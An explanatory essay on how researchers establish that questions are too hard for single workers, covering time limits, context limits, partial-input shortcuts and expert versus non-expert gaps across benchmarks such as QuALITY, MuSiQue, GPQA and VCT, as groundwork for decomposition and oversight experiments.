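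Reviewers mostly stopped before the 15-minute limit, although their score is often quoted as accuracy under that limit. For most types of task, the median time was between five and ten minutes. Reviewers gave a wrong answer, rather than "I don't know", to about 38% of the questions, and many of those who did could have kept reading. They earned 25 yuan per review whether or not the answer was right. The score therefore reflects how long they were willing to look as well as what they could find in 15 minutes.

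Accuracy also seems to have been rising when reviewers began to give up. Bai and colleagues labelled a question hard if at least two of the three models missed it and the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes. Reviewers eventually answered about 78 of the 311 hard questions correctly (25.1%). By that definition, these correct answers came after the tenth minute, and they contributed more than 15 percentage points to the reviewers' overall accuracy of 53.7%. Some may have been lucky guesses, since random guessing would also get 25% right.

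The reviewers' scores of 100% on the easy questions and 25% on the hard ones probably exaggerate the gap, because a single reviewer's attempt at a question both helped to label it easy or hard and counted towards the score. New reviewers would probably miss some of the easy questions and do better than 25% on the hard ones.

Reviewers also got 53.7% right when the text was longer than 128,000 words, compared with 47.2% when it was shorter than 32,000. The two groups had different mixes of tasks, so this doesn't mean that long texts are easier. But since nobody can read 128,000 words in 15 minutes, reviewers must have answered many of the questions about the longer texts from a small part of the text, even allowing for guesses.

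Bai and colleagues checked 70 questions against the evidence the writers had supplied and found 68 completely correct. This is good evidence that right answers exist, but it doesn't show how often a reader with a free day would reach them. R for human readers is therefore uncertain.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. Its writers made sure that another person could not answer any of the questions within ten minutes, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). Ten minutes is a weak test, because *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried when they had to spend at least two hours on each one before giving up.

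The same paper introduces 335 new questions about recent, obscure events. Three people tried each candidate question, and its makers kept it only if none of the three solved it within 30 minutes. A separate group then solved 31% of the kept questions under the two-hour rule, so people could solve many of them with more time.

| Questions | Time rule | Chance | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, four options | Cut off after 45 seconds | 25% | 48.2% |
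| QuALITY, two options, text only | 90 seconds with the text, 30 to answer | 50% | 62.5% to 70.2%, depending on how the wrong option was chosen |
| LongBench v2 | May give up after 15 minutes | 25% | 53.7% |
| BrowseComp | May give up after two hours | Near 0% | 30% |
| LiveBrowseComp | May give up after two hours | Near 0% | 31% |

The questions and the people differ from row to row, so the accuracies in the table aren't points on a single curve. The time rules also support different claims. A cut-off shows what people can do within that time. A minimum, such as the two-hour rule, is better evidence that a question is hard, because it prevents people from giving up after a few minutes.

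When questions are very hard, human scores no longer establish that anyone can reach the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore has verifiers follow the trail of web pages that each question's writer recorded and confirm that the answer fits every clue. They also check rival answers from several language models. Following a recorded trail is much easier than finding it, so verifiers can confirm answers that most searchers never reach.

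*BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a set of 300 questions that involve images as well as text, gave people with PhD-level expertise up to 30 minutes per question. Those who couldn't reach a reliable answer could stop and write down the main steps they had tried. Researchers studying decomposition can use these notes to tell whether someone was one step from the answer or never found a lead, and which part of the task a second worker would have to take over.

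### Hurried readers and people out of their depth

Many researchers who use time limits are interested in a different situation, in which a person must judge work they don't understand. A hurried reader may be a poor substitute for that person, because she knows what she is missing and can see that the right paragraph answers the question if someone shows it to her. A novice who listens to two chemists disagree may be unable to tell which is right, however long he listens.

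Rushing also changes how people think. Psychologists use deadlines to push people towards quick, intuitive answers, but *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the typical limit as 5 to 10 seconds, much shorter than any of those above. People react differently to time pressure. In *Testing the Test* (2024), specialists took a timed test on reading charts, and all of them said the time was too short. Three ran out of time on at least four questions, while three others coped better and thought the limit had helped them.

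*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports the most worrying result for experiments on assistance. Without a visible timer, people were about equally accurate whether they saw an AI's suggestion before their own decision, after it, or in a mixture of the two. With a timer, the mixture did worse than the others. Time pressure alone can therefore change the result of a comparison between methods.

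Parrish and colleagues concede that the time limit in their single-turn experiment made the task more artificial than they would have liked. They used it because, although a long text and a dense technical one can both be too hard for a judge, any competent reader can find the answer in the long text with enough time. The same kind of people can therefore supply both W and R, so the gap between them comes from time alone, which isn't possible with a knowledge limit.

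This is a good defence of the measurement, but it doesn't show that results will carry over to people who lack knowledge. Splitting a text among workers directly makes up for a lack of time. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read, so 27 people with 45 seconds each could read all of it. Adding more novices doesn't supply a chemist's knowledge in the same way. Success with hurried readers is therefore evidence about tasks with too much to read, and much weaker evidence about tasks that are too difficult to understand. Failure would be more informative, because timed reading is a favourable case for decomposition.

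Experimenters can reduce the effects of haste. The QuALITY timer started only after annotators had read the question, so the time pressure applied to searching the text. Counting blanks as wrong also helped, because people who miss a deadline may differ from those who meet it, and dropping their answers would distort the score. A more direct check is to remove the time limit and give each person only as much of the text as they could have read within it. If accuracy stays about the same, haste probably wasn't what made people fail.

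## Context limits and shortcuts through the input

Some experimenters use a context limit instead of a time limit. Each worker can spend as long as she likes on one chapter but never sees the rest of the book. The experimenters then have to show that nobody can answer the question from a single chapter.

Researchers can write the question so that no single part of the input contains enough information to answer it, which makes the limit hold by construction. Otherwise they have to give each worker one part, measure how often the workers fail, and report the score as W. A limit that rests only on measurement is less secure, because a more capable worker might find a clue that the tested workers missed.

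### A question that no single part can answer

Suppose three workers each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1 chosen by a fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even (the parity of the bits). A worker who holds a 1 knows that the number is odd if the other two bits match and even if they differ. Both cases are equally likely, so she is right 50% of the time, the same as someone with no bits. Two workers who pool a 1 and a 0 do no better, because the answer still depends on the third bit. A worker with all three bits can count the 1s and be right every time.

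W is therefore 50% and R is 100%, however capable the workers are. Decomposition solves the task easily. The first worker passes on her bit, the second reports whether the total so far is odd, and the third adds his own bit to get the answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing groups of models with single models, uses this example to show that pieces of evidence can determine the answer together even when each is useless alone.

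The result depends on the coins being fair and independent. If each bit has a 90% chance of being 1, a worker with one bit scores 82% by assuming the other two match, and a worker with two bits scores 90%. Ordinary texts are more like the biased coins, because someone who has read one chapter can often guess what happens in another.

A question may also seem to depend on information spread across the input, as the parity question does, when one paragraph is enough to answer it. HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, supplies ten paragraphs with each question, and a reader is supposed to need two of them. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says the bonobo was formerly called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions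 Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve, find that paragraph and copy the old name.

The hidden profile, a task from psychology, is a more lifelike version of the parity task. In the description in *Consilience* (2026), the facts that everyone in a group shares favour a wrong option, and the right one emerges only when members pool the facts that each of them alone holds. HiddenBench is a set of 65 such tasks for language models, and according to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), it distributes the clues so that no model can answer alone. Experimenters can check this because, in the procedure *BASIS* (2026) describes, each model first decides from its own information. W is the accuracy of those first decisions, which may fall below chance because the shared facts are misleading.

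A limit built into the task doesn't guarantee that the group will succeed. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile experiment, models that debated with split evidence scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Experimenters therefore need to measure R by giving one worker all the evidence.

*TeamGym* (2026) compares three conditions on legal, financial, medical and software problems. In the first, one model gets all the key facts. In the second, several models each get a share of the facts. In the third, the same models each get source documents that contain their share. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second measures the loss from communication, and any further drop in the third measures the loss from having to find the facts. Measuring W would require giving one model only its own share, which none of the three conditions does.

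Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every worker has the same input, communication between them can't add any information about the answer. It can still improve the score by giving the workers more chances to work on the problem, so a gain in this setting isn't evidence that the group overcame a context limit.

### QuALITY with most of the text missing

Nobody can prove that a question about a short story works like the three-bit example, so researchers measure partial-input baselines, the scores that models reach when part of the input is missing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, and then train and test a new model on the result.

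Pang and colleagues ran several checks of this kind on QuALITY.

| What the model or rule used | All questions | HARD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of option words found in the text, as a share of the option | 26.6% | – |
| Question and options | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| The same, with about 300 words retrieved using the question | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| The same, with about 300 words retrieved using the correct answer (development set) | 78.3% | 77.7% |
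| Whole text, untimed people | 93.5% | 89.1% |

The word-overlap rule picks the option with the largest share of its words in the text. It scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so this shortcut doesn't work, though subtler ones might.

The question-only score is 18 points above chance, so the check failed to rule out shortcuts in the questions and options. The model may have used general knowledge or patterns in how writers phrase correct answers. Some of these shortcuts were probably specific to QuALITY, because the same model scored only 36.5% when trained on RACE alone, a large set of reading questions from school exams. A decomposed system that scores 43% on QuALITY may therefore have used nothing from the stories.

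*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows only that a cue exists, not that other models use it. A person who has seen ten QuALITY questions is unlikely to have picked up the same patterns as a model trained on thousands. Experimenters can test whether a worker relies on a cue by changing the cue, keeping the relevant facts the same, and seeing whether the worker's answer changes.

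The 55.4% score came from a search model that ranked the sentences by their similarity to the question and a second model that answered from the top-ranked ones, kept in their original order. It was only 12 points higher than the score with no text. The result shows that these two models aren't enough to solve QuALITY, but it doesn't show why. The search may have missed the right sentences, the second model may have failed to use them correctly, or no 300-word selection may contain the answer.

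### Whether QuALITY needs the full passage

To make relevant excerpts easier to find, Pang and colleagues used the correct answer as the search query. The best model then scored 78.3%, still 15 points below the human score. They concluded that relevant excerpts are not enough and that the questions "require reasoning over the full passage".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison changes the reader as well as the text. People with the whole story did better than a small language model with an excerpt, but the model might have misread an excerpt that was sufficient. Even the models given as much of the text as they could hold scored no higher than 40%, so the models' reading ability was clearly a problem. The search could also have chosen the wrong 300 words, since a sentence that resembles the answer isn't always the one that justifies it. Even if 300 words are too few, 600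 might be enough.

The 78.3% is also a poor estimate of how much a reader can learn from the excerpts, because the choice of sentences reveals the answer. A model can do well by picking the option most similar to the excerpt, without understanding either. The scores suggest that this happened. When Pang and colleagues searched with the correct answer instead of the question, RoBERTa-base, a small model fine-tuned on QuALITY, rose from 40.0% to 78.3% on the development set. With the same search method, the models trained only on RACE gained just 3 to 9 points. Across all three search methods, they scored between 52.0% and 59.8% with answer-selected excerpts.

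Pang and colleagues caution that these results have very limited value in ordinary comparisons, because no model would have the answer at test time. A better test would give people either a well-chosen excerpt or the whole story and compare their accuracy. Until someone runs it, the best evidence comes from the untimed annotators, who seldom judged that a question needed even a third of the text.

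### Why a failed shortcut proves little

A low partial-input score can also be misleading, because a shortcut may depend on the whole input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one group of examples, A with B meant implication, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neither. A model that saw both sentences could get every label right by looking up the pair of codes, but one code alone did not help because each appeared equally often with all three labels.

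As in the parity example, neither half is enough on its own, but the combined task doesn't require understanding the sentences. If two workers solved it by exchanging code words, their success would show only that they could do that. A large gap between W and R therefore doesn't prove that combining the parts is difficult in an interesting way.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original data. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the cases it had previously gotten wrong. For example, it used the word "camera" to decide that "The young boy is crying" contradicted the first sentence, apparently because children in the training examples smile at cameras. A person would need to know more than that one word. Researchers can test many such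 combinations but can't list every possible one.

### Two steps that turned out to be one

Min and colleagues tested how much of HotpotQA a model could solve without combining paragraphs. Their model read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the one from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain an answer. It scored 67.1 out of 100 on F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the official answer. The best published system at the time scored 69.8, though on a different set of test questions.

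This model is like ten workers who never talk, plus a rule that picks the most confident one. A group could therefore score 67 on HotpotQA without combining any facts. To show that a group did combine facts, experimenters would need it to beat both this baseline and the score of a typical worker with one paragraph.

People could often answer without the missing facts too. Min and colleagues took 200 questions in which one paragraph supposedly leads to another, and removed whichever of the two didn't contain the answer. Graduate students scored 82.1 with the remaining nine paragraphs, while a different group scored 87.4 with all ten. The nine always included the answer, so these readers had an easier task than a worker given a random paragraph. They could also compare paragraphs and notice, for example, that only one was about an animal.

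Min and colleagues classified 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both steps. Another 35 had weak distractors (irrelevant paragraphs meant to mislead the reader), so only one paragraph offered the right kind of answer. Another 26 contained redundant wording. One of these asked which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, had founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company has only one founder, so the description was unnecessary. Eight were ordinary one-step questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

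When Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with paragraphs especially likely to mislead their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on similar distractors recovered most of the loss, bringing the score to 60.1. A low score may therefore mean only that a model hasn't yet learnt the shortcut for a new set of distractors.

Larger collections can also hide shortcuts by making the relevant paragraphs harder to find. With 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, the model scored 39.1, but adding the two intended paragraphs raised its score to 53.1. Much of its failure came from the search, so the low initial score didn't show that the questions required combining facts.

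However, the model was close to chance on comparisons such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, because one person's birth date isn't enough to answer them.

### How MuSiQue makes each step depend on the last

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the 24,814 questions in *MuSiQue* to prevent these shortcuts. They started with simple questions from five existing sets and joined two whenever the answer to one appeared in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The longest questions have four steps.

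The designers explain why the connections between steps matter. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It answers a question with k steps correctly with probability pᵏ, which is 66% when p is 90% and k is 4. If it can also guess the last step correctly with probability r while ignoring the earlier ones, and r is 70%, it scores higher by guessing. The designers therefore want r to be below pᵏ.

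To find pairs in which the first question was unnecessary, Trivedi and colleagues removed its answer from the later question. In the example, this leaves "Who succeeded ___?" They gave this version to trained models along with the correct paragraph and nine distractors, and rejected the later question for that pairing if the models could reliably find the answer and its supporting paragraph. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed. The researchers also rejected first questions that models could answer without any paragraph, which left 74.5% of the first questions.

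The researchers also kept every simple question, intermediate answer and supporting paragraph in the training set out of the development and test sets. Each question came with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them were supporting paragraphs for other questions, so their style wouldn't give them away. Finally, crowdworkers checked the links between simple questions and wrote each chain as one natural question.

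Trivedi and colleagues then trained a model to select one paragraph and answer from it. It scored 32.0 F1 on MuSiQue and 64.8 on HotpotQA. People who saw all the paragraphs scored 78.0 and 84.5, which is 46 points higher than the model on MuSiQue and 20 points higher on HotpotQA. Without the test for weak links between a question's steps, the one-paragraph score on MuSiQue would have been 59.2. With an ordinary random split into training and test questions, it would have been 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question would have scored 69.5.

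These precautions reduced the shortcuts but didn't eliminate them. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the weak-joint test on the finished development set, using models trained on the final data, 21% of the last steps failed it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which still uses MuSiQue, excludes 22 training questions because they match a development question or one of its steps.

A harder version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A model must identify which copy is answerable and answer it, and it gets no credit for the pair if it misjudges either copy. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Researchers can use the same idea in decomposition experiments by removing one worker's key fact and checking whether the group detects that it can no longer answer. If the group confidently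 gives the same answer, it probably didn't need that worker.

### Models that remember the text

A worker given one chapter can draw on the rest of the book if she has already read it. Experimenters can ask people whether they have read the book, but they usually can't inspect all of a model's training data. QuALITY is especially vulnerable to this problem because its stories and articles come from public sources, and Pang and colleagues released the answers for the training and development sets.

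The simplest test is to ask the model each question without the text. The procedure is the same as for the question-only baseline, but it can measure something different. Pang and colleagues' small models mostly had to rely on cues in the questions and options, whereas a large modern model may also have learned the story in training.

Suppose a current model scores 70% on QuALITY without the text. If cues alone would give it 43.3%, and it remembers the answers to a share m of the questions, then 0.70 = m + (1 − m) × 0.433, so m is about 47%. This is probably an overestimate, because a stronger model may also be better at using cues. A better test would also give the same model, without the text, questions by the same writers about unpublished stories. Any advantage on the public stories would measure memory more accurately.

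Even if a model can't answer a question without the text, a page from the story might help it recognise the book and recall the rest. Experimenters should therefore also test it with passages that don't contain the answer.

General knowledge causes a similar problem even when a model has never seen the text. A worker who receives only Penelope Lively's birth date can still answer the comparison with Conan Doyle if she knows that he was a Victorian writer. A model that Trivedi and colleagues tested without the paragraphs scored only 4.6 F1 on MuSiQue, but later models that know more of Wikipedia could score higher, so researchers have to repeat the test for each new model.

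New texts avoid the problem until they become public. Experimenters can also change names and facts in an old text, as long as the text stays consistent and a reader can still find the answer. The parity task is easier to protect because experimenters can toss the coins again for every run.

### When the whole input fits

QuALITY texts average about 5,200 tokens, and the longest has about 7,800. Most of the models Pang and colleagues tested could take only 512 tokens at a time, so they faced a real context limit. Current models accept inputs many times longer, so an experimenter who wants one to see only part of a story has to withhold the rest. As with Ought's film reviews, the resulting W applies only under that restriction.

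A model's nominal window, the amount of text it accepts, can still be larger than the amount it uses well, as early results on QuALITY suggest. The LED model could fit every story in full, but its larger version scored at most 39.4% on the test set. RoBERTa-base scored 44.3% with 300-word excerpts after the same two rounds of training. The two models differ in other ways, and Pang and colleagues suspected that the long-input models needed more long training texts.

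In MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues increased the number of paragraphs from 10 to 20. The F1 score of a model that read all the paragraphs together fell from 54.1 to 42.3, although the input still contained every necessary paragraph.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why this gap matters for decomposition. An ideal reader of the whole text can do at least as well as any reader of separate workers' notes, because it could write the same notes itself and answer from them. But a real model may lose track of facts in a long input, be distracted by irrelevant ones, or use information less reliably in some positions than in others. Tran and Kiela use the term "effective context" for the information the model can still use. A model limited in this way may do worse than a reader of the notes, because workers who each read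 a short part may preserve facts that the single model would have missed.

Experimenters can measure the loss by keeping the necessary passages the same and changing the amount of text around them. Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions when it sees only those passages, 83% when they are embedded in 10,000 words of text, and 50% when they are embedded in 200,000. If all three inputs fit in the model's context window, the drop to 50% suggests a limit on how much context it can use. W is then 50%, and the 85% can serve as R. The experimenters should also vary the passages' position, since a model might do well only when the passages are near the beginning or end of the input.

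If accuracy stays at 85% at every length tested, the model has no context limit at those lengths, and splitting the text can't help by making it shorter. If accuracy drops as the text gets longer, splitting could help, but the workers still have to find the right passages without being told where they are.

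## Knowledge limits and the gap between experts and non-experts

Someone who never studied chemistry may be unable to answer a chemistry question even with all the information in the question and plenty of time. To show that a question is too hard for this reason, researchers test experts in the field and capable non-experts. If the experts mostly agree, the question probably has a definite answer. If the non-experts fail despite ample time and web access, searching doesn't make up for the training they lack. The expert–non-expert gap is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The experts' accuracy serves as R and the non-experts' as W.

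### How GPQA's makers tested their questions

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and another expert in the same field tried to answer it. After one round of revision, a third expert in the field tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted each question, with access to the web.

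Each question took roughly two hours of work: 30 minutes of writing, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole set cost about $120,000, excluding the lead researcher's salary.

The outsiders averaged over 35 minutes per question, partly out of interest and partly because the makers paid large bonuses for correct answers. This makes their failures more convincing than those of the LongBench v2 reviewers, who had no such bonus.

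*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA to test methods for detecting false statements by language models, and cites the human results. Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after GPQA's makers discounted mistakes the experts themselves recognised. Non-experts answered 34% correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

### Two figures for the experts

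In GPQA, experts agreed with the official answer 65% of the time. A review of their responses found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later explained how they had gone wrong. One physicist admitted to a careless mistake and pointed out that a solver could have skipped the calculation and ruled out the wrong options instead. Counting such cases as agreement raises the figure to 65% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 74%.

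For measuring headroom, 65% is the better value for R because it is what one expert scores on the first attempt. It is 31 points above the non-experts' 34%. Using 74% would increase the headroom to 40 points, but only because that figure discounts the experts' mistakes while the non-experts' mistakes still count.

The 74% figure is more useful for judging whether the questions have answers at all. It suggests that at most about 26% of them are faulty, though the share could be somewhat higher because an expert who guesses will match the official answer a quarter of the time. It could also be well below 26%, since two experts in the same subfield can know different things, and some of the remaining disagreements will be errors that an expert never noticed.

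The accuracy figures include lucky guesses, which a rough correction can remove. If people can answer a share k of the questions and guess blindly on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k) × 0.25. By this estimate, k is about 53% for the experts and 12% for the non-experts, who had web access. If the non-experts could often eliminate an option or two before guessing, the share they could answer was even smaller.

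GPQA also has a smaller subset, GPQA Diamond, with firmer expert support. For each of its 198 questions, either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Developers normally test models on Diamond, but the expert and non-expert scores of 65% and 34% are for the full collection. They don't apply to Diamond, where non-experts score below chance because of how the questions were selected.

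### Newer sets that tested both groups

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, asks about laboratory methods in virology and how to find out why an experiment failed. The original study compared models with expert virologists but did not test non-experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested non-experts on VCT and two similar sets, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT).

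Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science worked on these sets over two months. They alternated between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only the ordinary web. The experts, who had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

| Accuracy reported by Zhang and colleagues | Outsiders, web only | Outsiders with language models | Experts |
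|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| MBCT | below 25.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The experts scored lower than GPQA's 65%, but under a much harsher scoring rule. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% with ten.

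If a question has five statements and errors are independent, a person who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while 55% accuracy per statement gives 5% (0.55⁵). The VCT scores are what we'd expect if experts judged most statements correctly and outsiders did barely better than chance. Experimenters who want to detect small improvements should also score the individual statements. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by counting how many changes would turn each answer into the correct one.

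Both studies report a gap between experts and non-experts, but their non-experts differ. The VCT non-experts, who studied English or philosophy, lack general scientific training as well as knowledge of virology, so we can't tell how much of the gap a biochemist would close. If the workers in a decomposition experiment will be science graduates, 5.1% is probably too low a value for W.

The outsiders' pay may also have lowered their scores. Most were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to trust that the outsiders didn't cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a question they found hopeless. With only ten people, one unusually good searcher could have moved the averages noticeably.

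HPCT's human reference score comes from subsets of questions specific to each expert, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam. If the outsiders answered a broader mix, the difference in questions could explain some of the gap between 10.4% and 31.0%.

Experts miss nearly four in five VCT questions, which raises a more basic worry about whether the answers can be reached. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, but an individual expert's agreement with the answer key is much weaker support for the key than it is on GPQA.

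Models now provide better evidence than people do that VCT questions can be answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1%. No one would match half of such an answer key by luck. Beam could have seen the answers in training, but VCT is not among the sets whose answers Zhang and colleagues describe as public. So at least half of the text-only questions probably have answers that a system with enough knowledge can work out, and a value of R for VCT could come from models.

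Some expert-level test sets have human scores only from non-experts. Xu and colleagues' online participants scored low on Humanity's Last Exam, which shows that typical internet users fail it, but not whether a specialist would reach the official answers.

### Missing knowledge or missing time

The web contains most of what a chemistry graduate student has read, yet 35 minutes of searching didn't help non-experts more on GPQA. They may have been slow and would have found the answer after two hours, as many people did with BrowseComp-style questions. In that case, GPQA would be another test with a time limit. Or they may have been unable to recognise the relevant page even if they had opened it.

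The most direct way to separate the two is to check whether accuracy rises with time. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to record their best guess at regular intervals. On most of the sets, people with language models improved over time. People with only the web hardly improved, as we would expect if they lacked knowledge that searching couldn't supply. Low effort would produce the same result, though, and these participants had no bonus. The non-experts in GPQA had a strong incentive and still chose to stop after about half an hour on average, presumably because they no longer expected to make progress.

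Given enough time, a non-expert can learn what an expert knows. A physicist who can't answer a question about organic chemistry today might answer it after a year of courses. A claim that a task is too hard for an outsider therefore needs to state how long the outsider had, just as it would for a hurried reader. The evidence from GPQA covers roughly half an hour of work and gives little idea of how non-experts would do after a week.

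Researchers can also give participants the missing knowledge and see whether the task is still hard. Zhang and colleagues did this more or less by accident in a long virology design problem, where they gave participants the published paper on which the solution relied. These participants were programmers with a background in science or engineering. Those without language models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, which is no real difference. This was the only one of the study's eight sets on which models didn't help.

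Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, outsiders mainly lacked the right document, and a single worker who has it no longer needs much help. The researchers could have checked this with a group that didn't have the paper. The result is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

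Other knowledge can't be handed over in a document. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to language models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks, although it did help them grow cells. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Still, Hong and colleagues take the results as a sign that high scores on written tests may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

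### When more outsiders can't help

Dividing a task among more non-experts can make up for a lack of reading time, but it may not make up for a lack of knowledge. Ten political scientists who divide up a virology question can look up every term in it, but the person writing the subquestions may not know that the choice of cell line matters, so nobody looks into it. If the group fails, it may be because no member knew any virology, and such a failure is little evidence against decomposition.

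Experimenters can give experts the same procedure for dividing the work to find out whether non-experts failed because of the procedure or because they lacked knowledge. Suppose that non-experts score 34% alone and 36% when they divide the work, while experts score 65% alone and 64% when they divide it. The procedure barely changes the experts' score, so it is probably sound, and the non-experts failed for lack of knowledge. If the experts' score instead drops to 45%, the procedure loses information or confuses people, and it would hold back any group.

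An easier check is to have an expert list the facts and inferences each question requires, then test the workers on each one separately. Workers who can handle these pieces but miss the whole question are good subjects for a decomposition experiment. If they miss the pieces too, they can reach the answer only through luck or a better search. The check also works for models, which sometimes answer correctly about every fact a question requires but fail to combine them. Even a perfect score on the pieces doesn't show that a worker could have written the list, which decomposition also requires.

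A low average for individual outsiders doesn't establish that a group of them lacks the knowledge, because each may know a few answers that the others don't. If every outsider really knew 12% of the answers, and each knew a different random selection, at least one of ten would know the answer to 72% of the questions (1 − 0.88¹⁰). In practice the figure would be lower, because outsiders have mostly missed the same courses and so their knowledge overlaps.

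Multiple-choice results are a poor measure of how much a group knows. If three people guess at random among four options, at least one is right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), but the group has no way to tell which answer is correct. Questions that require a written response would show more clearly whether anyone in the group knew the answer.

The group also has to notice which member knows the answer, and non-experts are bad judges of their own answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants averaged about 35% with the web alone and 45% with language models when they said they were 100% confident. A rule that trusts the most confident worker would often pick the wrong worker.

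A physicist, a chemist and a biologist working together may do well on GPQA, but mainly because each question goes to the member who could have answered it alone. The average member's score would still be low, which makes the task look harder for one worker than it is. A better test would use questions that need two fields at once, such as the cardiology case that depends on neurology, and the experimenters would have to show that each specialist fails alone.

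Outsiders are unlikely to do well on GPQA, even by splitting up the questions. If people without training in the subject or AI help reached 60% this way, they would have found and combined knowledge that individuals with half an hour and a good bonus could not. That would be much better evidence for decomposition than a similar gain among hurried readers of QuALITY.

### When the helper knows more

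A knowledge gap between experts and non-experts is better suited to experiments in which a stronger model helps a person. The model has knowledge that the person lacks, so the pair can reach the answer, and experimenters can study whether the person can get it from the model and tell good advice from bad. A failure by the pair is therefore evidence about those skills, which a failure by ten equally ignorant workers would not be.

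Zhang and colleagues found that language models raised non-experts' scores on VCT from 5.1% to 27.7%, slightly above the experts' score. Non-experts who used the models outscored experts on three of the four test sets for which expert scores were available.

But the same outsiders often did worse than a model working alone. On MBCT they scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, they scored 42.2% and the best model scored 60.5%. They beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%, but they could use several models and the web, and some had found questions from that exam posted online.

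The large gain on VCT doesn't show that non-experts could supervise the models. Someone who copied every answer would also have gained a lot, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. To measure supervision, experimenters would have to count how often people caught the model's errors and how often they rejected its correct answers.

Sandwiching requires experts who outperform the model, but the best model already scored above the experts' 32.5% on MBCT, and Beam scores far above them on VCT. Experts therefore can't be the final judges on these sets unless they have the answer key, which comes from people who had longer to think or who knew the particular experiment. Researchers can still measure whether assisted non-experts improve, but they can no longer treat an ordinary expert's score as the best attainable.

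### How quickly the gap goes out of date

GPQA is no longer hard for the best models. In February 2026, Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast* reported a score of 94.3% on Diamond for Google's model. In September, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, or about 190 of the 198 questions, according to Vellum, a software company that compiled the results from OpenAI's announcement. Vellum called this the highest published score. The two scores differ by only three or four questions, which is too few to establish which model is better. Some of the remaining eight questions may have faulty answers.

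Later models may never get a widely reported score on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists the test among its legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported the model's scientific ability using newer tests of research workflows and physics reasoning.

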